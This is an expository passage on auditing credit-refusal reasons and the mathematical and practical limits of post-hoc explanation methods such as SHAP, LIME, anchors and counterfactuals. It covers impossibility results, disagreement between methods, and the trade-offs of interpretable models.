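An outside auditor who finds conflicting letters or mismatched decisions can ask for disclosure in stages:

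1. Ask the lender to preserve the relevant models, traces and opening keys.
2. Ask it to let an independent expert run the tests under a confidentiality agreement and report only the results.
3. If it refuses, take the evidence to a regulator or, through an affected applicant, to court.
4. Ask the regulator or court to order the lender to disclose the files, and check them against any published commitments.

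In the EU, the C-203/22 ruling lets the data protection authority or the court see trade secrets. In the United States, if a party fails to preserve electronic evidence in order to keep it from the other side, a federal court can presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to that party.

An auditor without legal powers may never overcome the lender's refusal. The auditor should then report that nobody could verify the lender's reasons, because "no failures found" would imply that the letters had passed.

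## What post-hoc explanations cannot establish

A lender acting in good faith can still send false reasons if it relies on an explanation method for something the method cannot show. Several mathematical results describe these limits, which hold even when the software computes every explanation exactly. Each result rests on assumptions that some credit models do not meet.

### What an attribution says about small changes

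Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied explanation methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it gives the factors add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate contribution from each factor, each factor gets the number it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

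Suppose a refused applicant uses 94 percent of their card limit and the reference case uses 30 percent. In three invented models, card use adds 1.10 log-odds at 94 percent and nothing at 30 percent, independently of the other factors. Card use therefore has a baseline Shapley value of 1.10 in all three models.

| How the contribution changes with card use | Contribution at 84% | Effect of cutting card use from 94% to 84% |
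|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 30% | 0.93 | Lowers the log-odds by 0.17 |
| Stays flat above 80% | 1.10 | None |
| Peaks at 84% | 1.30 | Raises the log-odds by 0.20 |

Nobody who sees only the figure 1.10 can tell these models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. If someone uses a complete and linear method to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way near an applicant, then

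$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all models that have the behaviour, of detecting it. Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models that lack the behaviour, of correctly reporting its absence. A rule that detects the behaviour at least 90 percent of the time in every model that has it will therefore report it about 90 percent of the time in some model that lacks it. Answering "yes" at random 90 percent of the time, without looking at the model, would do just as well.

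Like the table, the proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it between there and the reference cases until the attribution reaches whatever value is chosen. This requires some reference cases to lie outside the range of values in question, and a type of model flexible enough to be changed in this way. Neural networks of a reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, because a straight line that adds 1.10 between 30 and 94 percent has only one possible slope.

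The condition on reference cases limits what the theorem means for a refusal letter. In all three models, replacing 94 percent with the reference value of 30 percent lowers the log-odds by 1.10, and a letter that states only this can be true. The Shapley value does not support encouraging the applicant to use slightly less credit, because that advice depends on the effect of small changes.

The theorem describes the worst case, so real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. They used each method's explanations to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test, while LIME did much better on some of the non-image data.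 FinRegLab's study found the opposite order on complex credit models, but it addressed a different question and usually moved each input by a full standard deviation. A vendor that has validated a method for one claim therefore still has to validate it for any other claim.

### How many letters outsiders would need

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider outsiders who cannot query the model, such as a consumer group that pools the decisions and explanations its members received. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that should match the model's decisions inside that region. Anchors and LIME roughly fit this description, but Shapley values don't because they define no region.

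To check the rule, the group needs other people inside the region. If an anchor covers one applicant in 10,000 and the group has collected 5,000 other letters, the expected number of people inside the region is 0.5, and there is a 61 percent chance that there are none.

If $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region, the number of cases the group needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With far fewer cases, any method of checking will, for some model and some set of explanations, have at least a one in three chance of misjudging how often the explanations fail. The proof uses models for which a handful of cases per region look the same whether the rules are mostly right or often wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that checking is possible when the regions are large enough.

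The region an explanation covers can become tiny as the number of inputs $d$ grows. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With ten inputs that is one person in 19,683, and with twenty it is about one in 1.2 billion. Credit data may be less extreme than this example, and according to the paper, outsiders can check anchors on tables with few inputs. But for a model with hundreds of inputs, a consumer group probably cannot verify such explanations just by collecting more letters.

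### What a recipient can infer

Applicants usually read an explanation as information about other cases, such as what the bank would decide if their balances were lower. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines when an explanation supports such inferences.

Their definition starts with $\mathcal F$, the set of all models that the recipient considers possible. The decision narrows it to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give this applicant the same output. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, the models that would also give the same explanation. An explanation is informative if

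$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

where $S$ is a large enough random sample of other applicants and $|_S$ means the patterns of outputs that the models can produce for them. An informative explanation thus has some chance of ruling out a pattern that the decision alone left open.

The table gives the results for decision trees, which sort applicants using a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions an applicant can face.

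| Explanation | Tree of unlimited depth | Tree with a known limit on depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor that is right for most of its region | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor that is right for its whole region | Informative | Informative |
| Counterfactual: some approved record | Uninformative | Informative |
| Counterfactual: the nearest approved record | Informative | Informative |

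It is therefore slightly too strong to say that explanations work only for simple models. A perfect anchor guarantees the same decision throughout a region, and a nearest counterfactual guarantees a refusal for every record closer to the original. In practice, programs search for counterfactuals by trial and error and rarely guarantee they have found the nearest one.

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its output for records that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If every input is continuous, like a weight measured to many decimal places, no two applicants share a value. A deep enough tree can then put each of the other applicants in the sample in its own tiny branch and give them any outputs, without changing this applicant's SHAP values. Collecting explanations for a hundred applicants does not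 help, because a deep enough tree can match all of those explanations and still give the remaining applicants any outputs.

Credit files contain many counts, such as missed payments, that have the same value for thousands of applicants, so the proof does not directly apply to them. The definition also covers only what the recipient can rule out with certainty, and an explanation might still show which models are likely. However, "informative" is a low standard. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million end groups, and an explanation that excludes one pattern among so many may not help anyone.

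Günther and colleagues suggest that lenders send information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. An auditor with access to the model could verify a stated limit on the model's depth, but an applicant could not. The researchers' result concerns what people can infer from a reason, so a reason that is uninformative in this sense can still be true.

### Which limits a replacement test escapes

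In a replacement test, the auditor lowers the card use and reads the new score instead of inferring the effect from an attribution. A single run would distinguish the three models in the first table. The auditor can also create records inside a narrow region instead of waiting for real applicants to fall there.

The test still shows nothing certain about records that the auditor did not try. To conclude that no value of a factor would change the score, the auditor has to assume that the model cannot change too quickly. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for this. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the auditor tests $n$ random values in a range of length $\delta$, the chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is

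$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}$$

Because the output can change only so fast, an effect of that size must span a range of input values, and a random value has a reasonable chance of falling within it. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs detect the effect 92 percent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs. Without a limit on how fast the output can change, an effect could be too narrow for any number of runs to detect reliably.

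An auditor can estimate a reversal rate without this assumption. For any model, however irregular, 185 random draws are enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. If none of the draws reverses the decision, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6 percent.

A replacement test also describes only one version of a model. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on the first input and the other mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no single ranking can then place one of these inputs above the other and be faithful to both models. The auditor avoids this problem by testing the recorded version, but the result does not show what the next version will count against the applicant.

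### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

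Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' descriptions into six measures. Two of them are feature agreement, the share of top factors that two lists have in common, and rank agreement, the share that are also in the same position. If one method lists, in order, balances, missed payments, inquiries and file age, and another lists missed payments, balances, inquiries and employer type, feature agreement is 3/4 and rank agreement is 1/4.

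One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs than on a criminal justice dataset with seven, and at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. But LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95 percent of their top features on images divided into larger patches.

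The researchers also showed 25 people, most of whom had used such methods, pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. In 86 percent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be right, because LIME describes how the score changes near the applicant and SHAP divides up a gap between scores. But when they disagree, a lender cannot defend a reason merely by naming the recognised method that produced it. Agreement is also weak evidence that the explanations are right, because developers can train for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to adjust while training the model.

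### Who benefits from the ambiguity

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this ambiguity favours whoever gives the explanation. When engineers debug their own model, everyone wants the most useful explanation. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest. It doesn't have to falsify anything, because several choices are open to it:

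- The method. Four methods applied to the same person and model gave clearly different attributions.
- The settings, such as LIME's kernel width.
- The model. Linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions in a diabetes dataset, but could have different SHAP explanations even where they agreed.
- The reference data. In a constructed example with two groups of people, switching from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

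A program that produces counterfactuals also gives many to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, using a common type of model and a public German credit dataset.

These experiments show that a lender has some choice over the explanation it gives, but they do not show that lenders exploit that choice. The incentive argument still seems sound, and it is a good reason for the auditor, not the lender, to choose the reference case and the claim. If the lender chose them, it would have much the same freedom in a replacement test.

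Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly. That makes sense for an examiner looking for discrimination. In a reason audit, however, the auditor is checking the explanation itself, because the lender has told someone why it refused them and US law requires that statement to be accurate. The auditor tests the model directly to find out whether it is.

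They also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so no explanation is more correct than every other. This objection is strong when the question is open-ended, such as why the bank refused someone. It is much weaker against a definite claim, such as that replacing the card balances turns this refusal into an approval, because that claim is true or false regardless of which method suggested the balances.

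### Should anyone accept post-hoc reasons?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A black box here is a model too complicated for a person to follow.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, make a similar argument to a legal audience. They say the public wants the actual grounds for a decision, but methods such as LIME build a second, simpler model that imitates the original and then explain the imitation. The imitation must differ from the original somewhere, or it would be the same model. Babic and Cohen therefore call these explanations "insincere-by-design".

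They illustrate this with an imaginary law school that admits students based on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. A neural network makes the decisions, and a straight line approximates it. For applicants near the average, the two almost coincide. For someone with an LSAT score of 175, the cutoff for the grade average is about 3.0 according to the line but about 3.4 in the network. An applicant with that score who relied on the line and reapplied with a 3.2 would be rejected again.

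In the same example, however, the approximation is accurate for average applicants, and the auditor can run the network to find where it stops being accurate. Each letter concerns one decision, so the approximation does not have to match the network everywhere. Some post-hoc methods do not use a second model. Baseline Shapley, for example, runs the lender's own model on altered records, although a different reference case could give a different answer.

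Babic and Cohen's further objection, that LIME gives each applicant a different formula, seems less convincing. The network weighs grades differently at different exam scores, so accurate descriptions of it have to differ between applicants. Babic and Cohen compare LIME to someone who rejects a date for being under six feet tall and is then seen with a partner who is 5 feet 8. But that comparison fits a letter that presents a local result as a general rule, such as a minimum income that the model does not have.

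Another reply is that people also explain their own choices badly, as the experiments with stockings and photographs showed. This is a fair objection to anyone who would accept a loan officer's note without question while rejecting every post-hoc reason, but it does not excuse a false letter. It is reasonable to expect more from a model because a lender can rerun it with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an officer who has already read the file.

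Justifying a decision depends on explaining it accurately. If a bank's model refused an applicant because of their address, the bank cannot justify the refusal by defending its use of missed payments. Some legal scholars think justification matters more than explanation. Bordt and colleagues cite Mireille Hildebrandt's view that data protection law requires a company to justify its decision-making, not to explain its heuristics. Since then, the EU's Court of Justice has required companies to explain the procedure "actually applied".

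These arguments support rejecting a reason whose only evidence is the output of an explanation method, but not one that has also passed a replacement test for the claim it makes. If a lender will not allow such tests, the case for requiring a model that people can read is much stronger.

### The price of a readable model, and what it leaves open

Babic and Cohen accept that a readable model will sometimes be less accurate. In their law school example, the linear model makes 9 mistakes on 150 students and the neural network makes 6, but the data are invented, so the example doesn't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose in practice. Bordt and colleagues found similar accuracy for linear regression and a random forest on two medical datasets, which are far simpler than a large lender's files. In a 2019 article based on a competition in explainable AI, Rudin and Joanna Radin argued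 that people use black boxes where they do not need them.

None of this gives a reliable figure for credit, where the accuracy lost by using a readable model probably varies between lenders. A lender can measure the loss by training a complex and a readable model on the same old loans, setting both to approve the same share of applicants, and comparing defaults on later loans. Suppose each model approves 80,000 people, of whom 2,400 default under the complex model and 2,520 under the readable one. The lender can then weigh 120 extra defaults against the benefit of reading each factor's effect directly. The comparison is only approximate, because the lender doesn't know whether the applicants it originally refused would have repaid.

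A readable model still needs a rule for choosing the principal reasons. Suppose the law school publishes its formula, which is ten times the grade average plus the LSAT score, with a pass mark of 205. An applicant with a 3.3 average and an LSAT score of 168 gets 201 and is refused. The reason is low grades if the school compares the applicant with someone who passed with 3.7 and 168, but a low LSAT score if it uses someone who passed with 3.2 and 173, whose grades were worse than the applicant's. Both comparisons are accurate, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use. The leading reason on the bank's scorecard changed with the comparison group in the same way.

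Cheon and colleagues show how much the choice of explanation method matters, even for logistic regression. On FICO's data, no single factor listed could have reversed the refusal in 77.3 percent of SHAP lists and 92.7 percent of LIME lists. The two methods must therefore have given different lists to at least 15 percent of the refused applicants. A readable model makes it easy to check a reason once its meaning is settled, but the lender or the law still has to define what makes a reason principal.

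### True reasons that do not help the applicant

A reason may be accurate even if the applicant can do nothing about it. Cheon and colleagues give each factor a responsiveness score, which is the share of feasible changes to that factor that lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that factor scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot choose to change it.

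For the logistic regression on FICO's data, removing unchangeable factors raised the share of SHAP lists with at least one factor that could reverse the refusal only from 22.7 to 29.7 percent. Some applicants had no way to gain approval, so no choice of reasons could have helped them. They made up 22.2 percent of refusals under logistic regression, 31.3 percent under a random forest and 53.1 percent under XGBoost, another model made of decision trees. The lender's choice of model can thus affect how many applicants have no way to gain approval. The true percentages are probably higher, because the study ruled out only changes that are impossible for anyone.

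A letter that names a factor that can reverse the refusal may still mislead the applicant if it does not say how to change that factor. In another dataset, one applicant had a monthly income of $4,100. If nothing else changed, the applicant would have been approved only by earning at least $581 less. A letter that gave "income" as the reason would have named a factor that mattered, but almost any reader would have tried to earn more.

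Reasons are also useful for more than advice. Someone refused because of a past bankruptcy cannot undo the bankruptcy, but can check whether the record belongs to them. A reason can also reveal possible discrimination.

Cheon and colleagues would list reasons only for people who could gain approval by changing one factor. If no feasible change would work, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators. If several factors must change together, they suggest a warning not to treat the factors as independent. For the logistic regression on FICO's data, only 41 percent of refused applicants would receive a list of reasons. A US lender could not limit reasons this way, because Regulation B also entitles the other 59 percent to them. It could send every refused applicant the principal reasons and add a separate statement of which single changes, if any, would have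 led to approval.
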